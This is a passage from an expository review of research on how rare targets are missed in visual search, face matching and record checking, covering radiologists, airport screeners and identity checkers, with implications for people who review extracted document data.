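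Other evidence suggests that habit is not the whole explanation. *Relative Prevalence* describes an experiment in which people pressed one button for a red or blue rectangle and another for a green one. A red or blue rectangle appeared on half of the trials, so people used the two buttons equally often, but one of those two colours was rarer than the other. This difference in prevalence still affected how often people detected each colour and how fast they responded.

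Slips of the finger are likely to matter more for document reviewers who work quickly. People in the correction experiment took less than three seconds per display on average. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that such slips explain the errors of radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day. A reviewer who clicks "confirm" on forty fields in a row works at roughly the pace of the experiment, and might well see a mismatch just after confirming it. The reviewer can go back if the page is still on the screen, but this doesn't help with errors they never notice. A reviewer who spends several minutes on a file before approving it is unlikely to make such slips.

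### When one kind of error is rarer than errors in general

Few laboratory experiments test prevalence below 1%, because even at 1% people must view a hundred displays for each target they see. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, instead used records from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players inspect simulated X-rays of luggage for forbidden items. The records covered millions of trials, enough to measure how often players found items that hardly ever appeared.

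The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* gives results for players who looked for 78 kinds of forbidden item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Mitroff and Biggs fitted a logarithmic curve relating an item's frequency to the share of its appearances that players spotted, and the curve accounted for 92% of the variation between items. On such a curve, each tenfold drop in frequency lowers detection by the same number of percentage points. A drop from 1% to 0.1% therefore lowers detection as much as a drop from 10% to 1%, although the first drop involves far fewer targets.

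However, each frequency belonged to a different set of objects, and some objects are harder than others to recognise on an X-ray. Players also had fewer chances to learn what the rarest objects looked like, so some of the gap between 92% and 27% could be due to unfamiliarity. Unfamiliarity is a consequence of rarity, but a different one from a raised criterion or an early end to the search. It would call for training with examples, whereas training might not lower a raised criterion at all.

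The game shows that some targets can be much rarer than the overall prevalence suggests. Mitroff and Biggs give the example of mammography, where about 0.5% of cases are cancers but fewer than 0.05% show one sign of cancer, a distortion in the structure of the breast tissue. A radiologist who is used to finding cancers may still be unprepared for that sign.

Extraction errors can have the same structure. Suppose software makes 100 errors in 10,000 fields, of which 70 are misread characters, 28 are values taken from the wrong place, and 2 are amounts in the wrong currency. The overall prevalence of errors is 1%, but only 0.02% of fields have the wrong currency. A reviewer who checks 2,000 fields a day would meet a misread character about 14 times a day and a wrong currency about once every two and a half days. Wrong currencies would also be among the most expensive errors to miss.

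The comparison with the game is limited because players had to look for each kind of item, while a reviewer can notice that a value differs from the page without keeping a list of possible errors in mind. Someone who compares 4,380 with 4,830 can see the mismatch whether that kind of misreading is common or rare. The game is a better guide to errors that need a separate check. To catch a wrong currency, the reviewer has to look at the column heading as well as the number, and to catch a monthly salary entered as an annual one, the reviewer has to read the label. If those checks almost never reveal an error, the reviewer may stop making them but still compare the digits carefully.

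### What the pooled experiments show

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in a July 2026 meta-analysis. Each comparison was between a low-prevalence search, with targets in 1 to 30% of displays, and a search with targets in 40 to 60%. The meta-analysis does not include the 2005 experiment. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

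For the criterion, *g* was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). This is the medium-prevalence value minus the low-prevalence value, so the negative sign means that people demanded more evidence when targets were rare. If criteria follow a bell curve, the average person at low prevalence had a higher criterion than about 96% of people at medium prevalence. The effect size does not show how many more targets people miss, because it is measured in units of the spread between people rather than in units of the criterion *c*.

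Sensitivity did not change reliably (*g* = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). Results varied a good deal between studies. Caruso and colleagues expect a new study to find a criterion effect between −3.50 and −0.10, which is always in the same direction, but the sensitivity effect could be in either direction, between −0.66 and 0.92.

The new meta-analysis also examined what makes the criterion shift larger or smaller. The shift did not differ reliably between professionals and novices, or between searches with and without time limits. An earlier meta-analysis by Horowitz (2017) had found smaller shifts with simulated baggage, but the new one did not confirm this. The shift grew by about 0.05 for each extra percentage point of difference in prevalence between the two conditions. At that rate, a search at 2% prevalence would show a shift about 0.4 larger than a search at 10%, if both were compared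 with the same higher-prevalence condition.

The figure of −1.80 may be too large. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which can happen when journals reject small studies with weak results. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are a more likely cause, and note that a few unpublished null results would not overturn an effect this size. This is a fair defence of the effect's existence, but it is less reassuring about its size, because the most precise studies found the smallest shifts. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the publications lacked the necessary data.

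The pooled studies did not test prevalences as low as the error rates of the best extraction software. Most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2 and 5%, and the largest gap between conditions was 48 percentage points, which means a prevalence of 2% when the comparison is the usual 50%. The evidence therefore extends only to software that gets about 98% of fields right, not to software that gets 99.5% right.

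This matters because the two ways of extending the evidence give different predictions. On the straight line from the meta-analysis, going from 2% to 1% prevalence would add only 0.05 to the shift in criterion. On a logarithmic curve like the one from the phone game, each halving of prevalence lowers detection by the same amount, so going from 2% to 1% would do as much harm as going from 4% to 2%. Both could be right, because the line describes people's criteria and the curve describes their detection of particular items. A bank can't use either to determine whether a more accurate model will make its reviewers miss a larger share of errors.

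### Feedback makes the effect larger

Because experimenters know where the targets are, they can tell people after each answer whether it was right. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift was 0.97 larger in searches with this trial-level feedback than in searches without it, though the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 1.86. Summary feedback at the end of each block of trials had no reliable effect, but all six estimates for this kind of feedback came from one publication.

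The figures suggest that rarity still raises the criterion without feedback. If every pooled comparison had used trial-level feedback, subtracting 0.97 from 1.80 would leave a shift of about 0.8 without it. Some comparisons did not use it, so the best estimate for searches without feedback is higher. Two similar series of luggage searches also suggest that the effect persists. It appeared both in the series Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007, which gave trial-level feedback, and in the one Van Wert and colleagues published in 2009, which did not, but it was stronger with feedback.

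Feedback can raise the criterion because, when targets are rare, nearly all of a person's mistakes are false alarms. Suppose someone misses 7% of targets and reports a target in 7% of the displays that have none. In 1,000 displays, this person makes 35 misses and 35 false alarms at 50% prevalence, but 7 misses and 63 false alarms at 10% prevalence. Someone who hears about each mistake as it happens will conclude that they are reporting too many targets and become stricter about reporting them, which produces more misses.

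### The opposite effect

Without feedback, people sometimes become less strict about what counts as a target as targets become rarer. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, that ranged from very purple to very blue. The students said whether each dot was blue and never learned whether they were right. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some students. Those students began to call dots blue that they would have called purple at the start, while students who kept seeing the same mixture did not.

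Levari and colleagues named this prevalence-induced concept change, which means that people widen a category as its members become rare. It still happened when the researchers told participants that blue dots would definitely become less common, told them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed and people called fewer dots blue.

Two further experiments tested judgements other than colour. In one, people judged 800 computer-generated faces, and when threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral ones as threatening. In the other, which is closer to office work, people played members of an ethics board and decided which of 240 proposals for scientific studies to allow. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

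*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reports opposite effects with the same dots, depending on feedback. The analysis covered 51 people, who each judged 600 dots with trial-level feedback and 600 without it. In each condition, half of the first 200 dots were blue, but only 10% of the other 400 were. After this change, people called fewer dots blue if they got feedback, as the low-prevalence effect predicts, and more dots blue if they didn't. A second experiment, with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave similar results, except that people who started with the feedback condition did not widen the category when the feedback stopped. They seemed to keep the strict criterion they had just learned.

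Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback can still keep track of how often they say "yes". The person in the earlier example, with 7% misses and 7% false alarms, says "yes" 500 times in 1,000 displays at 50% prevalence but only 156 times at 10%. On their account, a person who doesn't realise that targets have become rarer takes this drop as a sign of being too strict and compensates by saying "yes" to more doubtful items.

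Visual searches have shown this reversal less clearly than judgments of single items. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 80% of displays in some blocks and 20% in others. When Ts were rarer, the 106 people who got feedback missed more of them and gave up sooner. The 98 who got no feedback did not reliably miss more, but they made more false alarms. A prevalence of 20% is high for data checking, so this is weak evidence about errors in one field out of a hundred. Caruso and colleagues describe recent experiments on spotting road hazards and diseased blood cells in which low prevalence made people stricter only when they had feedback. Without it, there was no reliable shift either way. Lyu and colleagues mention the same pattern in fingerprint examiners.

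Fleck and Mitroff's result does not fit this pattern. They gave no feedback, yet people without a correction key missed 31% of rare tools, about as many as in the 2005 experiment. The most likely reason is that participants knew how rare the tools were. A message before every set of 200 trials told them whether prevalence would be high, medium or low, so they had no reason to take a long run of "absent" answers as a sign that they were being too strict. Instructions can shape expectations as well as experience can, and Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021) found that small differences in what people read beforehand had a large effect on searches without feedback.

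Instructions do not fully explain the results either, since students who knew that blue dots would become rarer still widened what they counted as blue. But they did not know how much rarer the dots would become, and the border between blue and purple is open to interpretation, unlike the one between a hammer and a parrot.

### Reviewers who never hear about their misses

A document reviewer who approves a wrong income figure seldom finds out. Given the evidence about feedback, reviewers should therefore show a smaller criterion shift than people in the original experiments. Caruso and colleagues say that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overestimate the effect in many real jobs. For this reason alone, the 30% miss rate from 2005 is a poor forecast of how often a bank's reviewers will miss errors.

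But reviewers can learn in other ways that errors are rare. A bank that tells its staff the software is 99% accurate gives them much the same information as the message before each set of trials in the correction experiment. Reviewers also get feedback from the work itself. Someone judging a purple-blue dot has nothing to check it against, but a reviewer who compares a typed value with the page sees at once whether they match. After a few thousand matches, the reviewer knows that errors are rare without being told.

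This self-supplied feedback leaves out the errors the reviewer misses. If 1% of fields are wrong and the reviewer misses 30% of the errors, the reviewer finds an error in only 0.7% of fields and will think the software is more accurate than it is. A reviewer who then checks less carefully will find even fewer errors, which seems to confirm that impression.

Any feedback from other people could also be lopsided. If a colleague complains when a reviewer changes a correct value but nobody notices when the reviewer passes a wrong one, the reviewer hears only about false alarms. People who get feedback after each trial at low prevalence are in a similar position, because nearly all their mistakes are false alarms. This feedback should likewise lead the reviewer to report fewer errors.

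The direction of the bias probably depends on the kind of field. As real errors become rare, a reviewer without feedback might start to count more entries as wrong where the source is ambiguous, as with faint handwriting, abbreviated addresses and payslips with several kinds of pay. The reviewer might "correct" a street name because the software wrote "St" for "Street", or change a doubtful 7 that was right. But a reviewer can't stretch the meaning of "wrong" to include a clearly printed 4,830 that the software has copied as 4,830.

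Suppose 400 of 10,000 fields are correct but look doubtful. A reviewer who wrongly changes 2% of them adds 8 errors to the data, while one who changes 10% adds 40. If each reviewer also catches 70 of the software's 100 errors, the first leaves 38 wrong fields and the second leaves 70. An organisation that counted only missed errors would rate them equally, because both missed 30.

Training could influence how strict a reviewer's criterion is. In the shape experiment, people who had feedback first stayed strict after it stopped, so a new reviewer who practises with feedback on realistic batches, in which errors are rare, may carry a strict criterion into the job. It is unknown how long this would last, because the experiment went straight from one condition to the next, while a reviewer might work for months after training.

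Even if the lack of feedback keeps reviewers' criteria low, it may not stop them from skipping comparisons. When Lyu and colleagues made blue dots rarer, people answered about 30 milliseconds faster, with or without feedback. With the shapes, they sped up by 57 milliseconds with feedback and 19 milliseconds without it, though the latter change was not reliable. But Cox found no reliable change in how long people without feedback searched before answering "absent". People had much less to skip in these tasks than reviewers have in a file of forty fields, because a single dot requires no searching and a display of letters requires little.

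## Studies of radiologists and airport screeners

Radiologists train for years and know that a missed cancer can kill, whereas a student who misses a hammer among toys in an experiment does no harm. One might therefore expect radiologists to resist the low-prevalence effect.

Testing radiologists at realistic prevalence is difficult. Wolfe (2016) writes in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that only three or four of every thousand women screened in North America have breast cancer, and that a radiologist might read thousands of mammograms in a year but could not read that many in an afternoon test session.

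### Test cases in a working clinic

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, ran half of their experiment inside a Boston hospital. They chose 100 mammograms, 50 with a visible cancer and 50 from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two more years. They gave the cases invented names and records, then added them to the hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The 14 radiologists, who had 5 to 30 years of experience, had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a case as a test.

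Only one radiologist read each case. The added cases raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, the same as the error rate of software that gets 99% of fields right.

Nine months after this phase ended, six of the same radiologists each read all 100 cases in a laboratory in about three hours. This time, half of the cases they read had cancer.

| | Clinic, about 1% prevalence | Laboratory, 50% prevalence |
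|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. The laboratory figures exclude any case that a radiologist had already read in the clinic, but including them did not change the pattern.

The clinic missed 15 cancers. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The seven are better evidence of a prevalence effect, because a cancer that all six readers find is clearly within a radiologist's ability to detect. The other eight are weaker evidence because at least one of six readers will often find a cancer that a single reader missed, whatever the prevalence.

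Wolfe notes that the 30% miss rate is within the usual estimate for breast screening, 20 to 30%, and suggests that rarity might cause perhaps half of the errors. This is a loose estimate. The test cancers were fairly subtle, and some came from mammograms that a radiologist had read as normal a year or two before the cancer was found. All of them were visible, at least in retrospect. *Why we still miss breast cancers* reports that nearly half of missed breast cancers are visible on earlier images. Rarity can't explain why radiologists missed those that weren't visible.

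### What else differed between clinic and laboratory

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. In the clinic, the radiologists believed they were making decisions about real patients, while in the laboratory they knew they were in a study and read the cases in one sitting.

Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because motivation should have been higher when patients seemed to be real. But people who know that someone is scoring them may try harder than they do on an ordinary day. False alarms also do less harm in a laboratory, where no healthy woman has to come back for more tests. Radiologists might therefore report doubtful cases more often there, even if cancer were equally rare in both settings.

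A cleaner comparison would be hard to arrange. If half of the mammograms in a clinic showed cancer, the radiologists would notice at once. A laboratory study with 1% prevalence would need 5,000 cases to include the same 50 cancers, and each radiologist would need 150 hours to read them at the pace of the actual study. As a compromise, Evans and colleagues suggest that future studies insert the same cases into both screening and the follow-up clinic, where cancer is more common.

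The false alarm rates suggest that a stricter criterion accounts for only part of the increase in misses. If one treats each group as a single reader, sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.8 in the laboratory to 1.4 in the clinic, while the criterion (c) rose from −0.28 to 0.16. Had only the criterion changed, reducing false alarms from 27% to 20% would have raised the miss rate from 12% to about 17%, but the clinic's miss rate was 30%. Shorter or less thorough searches may also have reduced detection.

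The sample is too small to settle this. The clinic's false alarm rate is based on ten false alarms in 50 healthy cases, so the true rate could be 12%. At that rate, a stricter criterion alone would produce a miss rate of 27%.

The study does show that professionals can miss many visible targets at 1% prevalence without hearing about every mistake. Wolfe describes the feedback that experts get in clinics and airports as partial at best. A radiologist who calls back a healthy woman may learn the result of her next test, whereas a woman with a missed cancer goes home and may never return to the same clinic. (In the study itself, radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to report it as abnormal.)

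### Cytologists and airport officers

Wolfe reports similar effects in two other professions. Evans, Tambouret and colleagues (2011), in *Prevalence of abnormalities influences cytologists' error rates in screening for cervical cancer*, found one among specialists who examine cervical cells for signs of disease. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found another among new airport officers.

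The airport study varied feedback as well as prevalence. According to Caruso and colleagues, the officers completed a short block with many targets and feedback after every answer, between longer blocks with few targets and no feedback. They may have done better in the short block partly because they were learning from their mistakes. But if they behaved like the people in the laboratory experiments, the lack of feedback should have made them more willing to report a threat in the longer blocks, and they still missed more threats there.

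New officers have learned what threats look like but have not yet spent months looking at harmless bags, so their results may differ from those of experienced officers. Some airports also use threat image projection, in which software adds pictures of weapons to the X-rays of real bags, so officers at a working checkpoint may see more threats on screen than passengers carry.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) cites a much higher miss rate for airport baggage screeners, as high as 95%. This figure is weak evidence about the effect of rarity, because there is no matching miss rate for the same threats at a higher prevalence. Screeners might have missed most of those items even if half of all bags had contained one.

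*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review, reports that as prevalence falls, searchers look at fewer objects in each display, answer "absent" sooner, and become less willing to report a target. Both thresholds in Wolfe and Van Wert's model therefore seem to matter in baggage screening.

Not every study of experts has found the effect. In the blood cell experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, experts became stricter only with feedback, just as novices did. These results may differ from those in mammography because radiologists already know how rare cancer is. In an experiment without feedback, participants may have to work out the prevalence from images they find hard to classify.

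Expertise made no reliable difference to the criterion shift in the 2026 meta-analysis, and *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) found that security professionals failed to detect rare fake identity cards. Professionals may still differ in how strongly they are affected. Evans and colleagues had to treat the whole clinic as one observer because each radiologist saw only a few of the test cases, so their data can't show whether some radiologists barely changed. Novices differ widely. Peltier and Becker cite an experiment with 40 people in which three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them.

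### Why a flat accuracy score can hide more misses

The best-known evidence against a prevalence effect in radiology is a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues (2003). They found that changing the prevalence of disease did not change the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a standard measure of diagnostic accuracy. The Boston clinic study measured something different, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

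To draw an ROC curve, researchers ask readers how confident they are that each case is abnormal. They calculate the hit rate and false alarm rate at each cut-off on the confidence scale and plot one against the other. The area under the curve depends only on the order of the ratings. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

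Suppose a radiologist rates four women with cancer at 80, 60, 45 and 35 out of 100, and four healthy women at 50, 30, 25 and 20. If each woman with cancer is paired with each healthy woman, the one with cancer has the higher rating in 14 of the 16 pairs, so the area under the ROC curve is 0.875. If the radiologist calls back every woman rated 40 or more, the radiologist misses one of the four cancers and calls back one of the four healthy women.

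Suppose cancer becomes rare and the radiologist, knowing this, scores every case 15 points lower. The cases stay in the same order, so the area is still 0.875. But two of the four cancers now fall below 40, which doubles the miss rate to 50%. No healthy woman has to return.

In signal detection theory, when the two bell curves are equally wide, the area under the ROC curve depends only on d′, so it doesn't change with prevalence. An ideal reviewer with a d′ of 3 misses far more errors at 1% prevalence than at 50%, but the area is 0.98 in both cases.

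Gur and colleagues' own data fit this explanation. Evans and colleagues report that when Gur's group reanalysed the data in 2008, the confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way consistent with a shift in criterion. The original finding still counts against the idea that these readers were stopping their searches early. A reader who never looks at a tumour has no reason to rate that case above a healthy one, so frequent skipping should have reduced the area under the ROC curve. However, readers may search more thoroughly in a laboratory than in a clinic.

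The word "sensitivity" adds to the confusion because in medicine it usually means the hit rate, as Wolfe points out, while psychologists use it for d′. A doctor could say that sensitivity fell from 88% to 70% in the Boston study without contradicting a psychologist who says that rarity leaves sensitivity unchanged in most laboratory searches.

The choice of measure can also affect whether sensitivity in the psychologist's sense appears to change. The usual formula for d′ assumes that evidence from targets and non-targets varies equally. Targets may vary more, since a gun is obvious from the side but hard to recognise end-on. Suppose the distribution of evidence from targets is 1.67 times as wide as that from non-targets, and its average is 3 units higher. If a searcher moves the criterion from 1 to 2 units above the non-target average, the miss rate rises from 12% to 27%, and the calculated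 d′ rises from 2.2 to 2.6 even though the searcher is no better at telling targets from non-targets. This effect could hide a real loss of sensitivity at low prevalence.

All these measures become harder to use when one case contains many possible targets. A cervical slide can hold thousands of cells, and a cytologist may correctly mark one abnormal cell, overlook another and mark a healthy one. Wolfe describes "free response" methods that handle this by using the number of false alarms instead of a proportion. A file of forty fields presents the same problem. If a reviewer returned the file because of an address that was correct and never noticed that the income was wrong, a score based on whole files would count this as a success.

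### From images to documents

The Boston radiologists showed the low-prevalence effect despite their training and the high stakes, so a bank should not assume that experienced reviewers will catch rare errors just because they understand the consequences. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a radiologist can look closely at a faint patch and remain unsure, while most extraction errors are obvious once a reviewer looks at them.

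Eye-tracking research gives a rough idea of how much this might help. Wolfe describes how researchers have long divided radiologists' misses into three kinds. In search errors, the eyes never land on the target. In recognition errors, they rest on it for less than about half a second. In decision errors, the radiologist looks at the target for longer but still doesn't report it. Researchers have traditionally found the three about equally common. The mix for documents is unknown, but if it were the same and clear print removed all the decision errors, a 30% miss rate would fall to 20%.

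Experts can also miss obvious targets. Wolfe and two colleagues put a picture of a gorilla into a set of chest scans and asked 24 radiologists to search the scans for lung nodules, which are small, round and white. The gorilla was large and black, and only four radiologists reported it. A reviewer concentrating on digits might similarly fail to notice that the payslip belongs to someone else.

Radiologists now often scroll through hundreds of images of the same organ instead of looking at one flat picture. Wolfe sees signs that search errors make up a larger share of their misses when they scroll, possibly because people overestimate how much they have examined. A reviewer scrolling through an eighty-page audit report could make the same mistake, particularly when looking for omitted rows.

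Radiologists also become less likely to report a second abnormality after finding a first. This is called "satisfaction of search", after an early theory that they stop looking once they have found something. Later work showed that stopping early contributes in some cases but is not the general explanation. A reviewer who has just corrected one value in a file may therefore be more likely to miss the next error, even if errors are common in that file.

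## Experiments on comparing identity photos and typed records

A screener looking for weapons studies one picture and has to remember what weapons look like, whereas a document reviewer compares an extracted value with the page and decides whether they agree. People make the same kind of decision as the reviewer when they compare a traveller's face with a passport photo, or typed records with the original paper forms. In both tasks the target is a disagreement, and disagreements are usually rare.

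Mismatches are harder to judge in faces than in typed records. Two photos of one person can look different and photos of two people can look alike, so even a careful checker may remain unsure. A typed number such as 4,380 either matches the form or doesn't. Experiments with faces are therefore better evidence about how the rarity of mismatches affects people's criterion for reporting one, while experiments with typed records are better evidence about whether people make every comparison.

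### Rare impostors

Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, showed people pairs of face photographs taken an average of 1.5 years apart. Half of the pairs were mismatches (photographs of two different people) in one condition, and 10% were in the other. According to Medical Xpress (2014), each person judged more than 200 pairs, and people missed about 20% of the mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatches. *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching* (Davis, Dray and colleagues, 2021) reports that they missed 45% when only 10% of the pairs were mismatches.

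Signal detection theory would allow for an even larger rise. If people in the 50% condition also rejected 20% of the genuine pairs, their d′ was about 1.7. At 10% prevalence, a person with that d′ who maximised correct answers would miss 68% of mismatches. People moved towards that strategy but stopped well short of it, as did Wolfe and colleagues' observers when searching for objects.

Papesh and Goldinger then tried to remove the effect by letting people correct their answers, requiring them to rate their certainty to confirm each decision, and offering them a second look at the faces. The effect persisted each time. A correction key had removed most of the effect in Fleck and Mitroff's search for tools among toys, so mistaken keypresses seem to matter much less with faces.

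A second look should also help people who decided too hastily. Davis and colleagues note that people answered mismatched pairs faster when they were wrong than when they were right. People may have looked less carefully in those cases, but they would also be quick to accept an impostor who closely resembles the card's owner, so the speed of the wrong answers doesn't show that anyone decided too hastily.

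People are poor at matching faces to photos even when invalid photos are common. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, sent 34 students to 30 officers at the Sydney Passport Office. The students presented valid and invalid photos equally often, and the valid ones were only days old. The officers accepted 14% of the invalid photos and rejected 6% of the valid ones. Officers with more years in the job did no better.

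### Whether the effect depends on feedback

*You shall not pass* (Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments in which students compared a face with the photo on an identity card. The photos became less alike from one experiment to the next, and the last two experiments also varied the feedback.

| Experiment | Students | Photos of the same person | Pairs per student | Mismatched pairs | Feedback |
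|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | Taken on the same day | 140 | 20%, 50% or 80% | After mistakes |
| 2 | 83 | At least six months apart | 100 | 10%, 50% or 90% | None, after mistakes or after every pair |
| 3 | 85 | A selfie and a card photo, at least a year apart | 100 | 10%, 50% or 90% | None, after mistakes or after every pair |

In the first experiment, students had to look at a penalty screen for four seconds after wrongly accepting a mismatch and two seconds after wrongly rejecting a genuine pair. They were more willing to accept a pair when mismatches were rare, but their sensitivity (d′) did not change reliably.

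In the other two experiments, prevalence affected accuracy only among students who received feedback. Feedback made them better at judging whichever kind of pair was common and worse at judging the rare kind. Weatherford and colleagues attribute this to the way feedback directs attention. When 90% of pairs are genuine, most feedback is about genuine pairs, so students learn to look for features that two photos of one person share. They will then find such features in a convincing impostor too.

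The lack of an effect without feedback is weak evidence because the groups were small. The study split 83 students among nine combinations of prevalence and feedback, so each group had about nine. At 10% prevalence each student saw ten mismatches, so the group without feedback judged only about 90. A moderate rise in misses could easily go unnoticed in so few decisions. In the third experiment, the criterion did differ with prevalence among students without feedback, but the 10% and 90% mismatch groups produced similar ROC curves. An ordinary prevalence effect would have shifted these two groups in opposite directions.

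Other experiments fit the idea, argued by Papesh, Heisick and Warner in 2018, that the low-prevalence effect occurs only when people get feedback. Weatherford and colleagues point out that two earlier teams who found no effect of rarity on face matching had given no feedback after each pair. One of these teams, Bindemann, Avetisyan and Blackwell, showed people 50 pairs. The first 49 contained either 24 mismatches or none, and the last was always a mismatch. In several versions of the experiment, people who had seen 24 mismatches were more likely to miss the last one than people who had seen none.

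But that result has another possible explanation. The two faces in the last pair were much more alike than those in the earlier mismatches, with an average similarity rating of 0.56 compared with 0.20. People who had seen 24 obvious mismatches may have learned to expect obvious ones. A document reviewer could likewise learn to expect obvious errors from software that mostly makes that kind, such as putting a name in a date field, and then accept an income that is wrong by one digit.

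When mismatches are rare, people may become worse at telling them from genuine pairs, as well as more willing to accept them. In the second and third experiments, d′ varied with prevalence, whereas it had held steady in most searches for objects. Part of this variation may come from how researchers calculate d′. The formula doesn't work when someone makes no mistakes of one kind, so they replace a perfect score with a lower one. Under the rule as Weatherford and colleagues print it, a student who catches all of 10 mismatches is scored as catching 80%, and one who catches all of 50 as catching 96%. This lowers the measured d′ wherever one kind of pair is rare. The areas under the ROC curves, which don't depend on this rule, were also modestly smaller at 10% prevalence than at 50% (0.42 compared with 0.48 in the second experiment, counting only the part where the curves overlap).

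Weatherford and colleagues also conclude that the effect grows when photos of the same person vary more. This makes sense, because someone who has seen many genuine pairs that look different will attribute the next difference to a haircut or a new camera. But the later experiments also made mismatches rarer, at 10% instead of 20%, and used different faces, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of photo variation.

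Typed values vary in a similar way. Software may correctly turn "3 April 1980" into "1980-04-03" and "St" into "Street", so reviewers get used to correct entries that differ from the printed text. A reviewer who has approved a thousand reformatted dates may also approve one with the day and month swapped. If the software copied every value exactly as printed, any difference would mean an error.

### Telling people how rare mismatches are

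Bank reviewers rarely get feedback on their misses, but they usually know that the software is accurate. Davis and colleagues tested the effect of such knowledge in two similar experiments, only one of which let people know roughly how many pairs were mismatches. Everyone judged 50 pairs, of which 10%, 50% or 90% were mismatches, and learned their score only at the end.

The 769 people in the first experiment received no information about prevalence. Those with ordinary face recognition ability caught a larger share of mismatches when mismatches were rare, which is the reverse of the usual effect. Similarly, students in a study by Levari and colleagues had called more dots blue when blue dots became rare. The other participants in the first experiment were super-recognisers, people in about the top 2% for recognising faces. Prevalence made no reliable difference to the share of mismatches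 they caught.

In the second experiment, 841 people with fairly high ability read beforehand that most pairs matched, that most did not, or that about half did.

| Share of pairs that were mismatches | Mismatches missed | Genuine pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 19% |
| 50% | 14% | 20% |
| 90% | 11% | 30% |

Most of this effect came from rare genuine pairs, although Davis and colleagues describe it as the expected low-prevalence effect. When genuine pairs made up 10% of the total, people rejected 30% of them instead of 20%. Mismatches correspond to extraction errors, and people missed 15% of them at 10% prevalence and 14% at 50%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

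This is one of the more reassuring results for a bank, whose reviewers are in a similar position. But each person in the 10% condition saw only five mismatches, and Davis and colleagues recruited the 50% group later than the other two. People who check only fifty pairs also have little time to form a habit of accepting. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people who had no feedback but knew that tools were rare searched 1,000 displays, 2% of which contained a tool, and still missed 31% of the tools. A working day of checking data with an error rate of 1 or 2% is closer to those conditions than to the ones in Davis and colleagues' experiment.

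### People who check identity for a living

In three further experiments published in 2021, Weatherford and colleagues compared members of the public with people who check identity cards at work. The first experiment had 78 participants, 24 of them professionals. The second and third had 704 and 1,462 participants, and the researchers divided the professionals into bar staff and security staff, such as police officers and guards. Each participant judged 100 pairs, of which 10%, 50% or 90% were mismatches. In the two larger experiments, participants compared a passport photo with a looping video of a person turning their head, which is closer to meeting a traveller at a desk.

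Professionals and the public showed the same prevalence effect. Bar staff did no better, although Weatherford and colleagues had thought they might, because they probably see more false cards than airport or border officers do. In all three experiments, the size of the shift in criterion depended on feedback. The two larger ones included more than 2,000 people, so there is little doubt that feedback increases the shift, but the experiments from 2020 were too small to show that the shift disappears without it.

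The researchers also used feedback to direct people's attention. In the second experiment, some people saw each pair again after answering and had to consider what was similar or different about the two faces. In the third, they did so only after a mistake. Neither method reliably reduced the effect. According to Weatherford and colleagues, other researchers had not reliably reduced it either, using warnings about errors or short bursts of trials in which mismatches were common.

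The professionals did no worse than the public, even though years of looking at cards that were nearly all genuine could have made them readier to accept any card. Weatherford and colleagues suggest that professionals may treat an experiment as separate from their job. If so, their answers may not show how they behave at a checkpoint, where they expect false cards to be much rarer than one in ten.

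The third experiment ended with a questionnaire about work and training. Among the 403 professionals who checked cards in their current job, neither years of experience nor days of training predicted how many mismatches they missed. Those who used digital aids at work missed about 12 percentage points more than those who didn't, although nobody had an aid during the test. The aids ranged from watermark checkers to software that compares faces with police photographs. This correlation doesn't show that using aids makes people miss more. People who rely on aids may lose practice in comparing faces, but employers may also be more likely to buy aids for staff who need them.

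Recruitment was a weakness of the two larger experiments. The professionals joined through an online panel and described their own jobs, and the researchers did not ask for their employers' names. But other evidence also suggests that experience doesn't help. In *Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice*, Papesh compared more than 800 notaries, who check identity before witnessing documents such as mortgage papers, with bank employees and students. Practice on the job had not made the notaries better at matching faces to photos.

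Experience may help people more in checking documents than in comparing faces. White and colleagues suggest that passport officers fail to learn from experience because they seldom find out whether they were right. People who check printed numbers have less to learn about judging a match than people who compare faces, and more to learn about where to look. Over years of practice, a reviewer could learn which line of a payslip gives the gross income, or which templates the software tends to misread.

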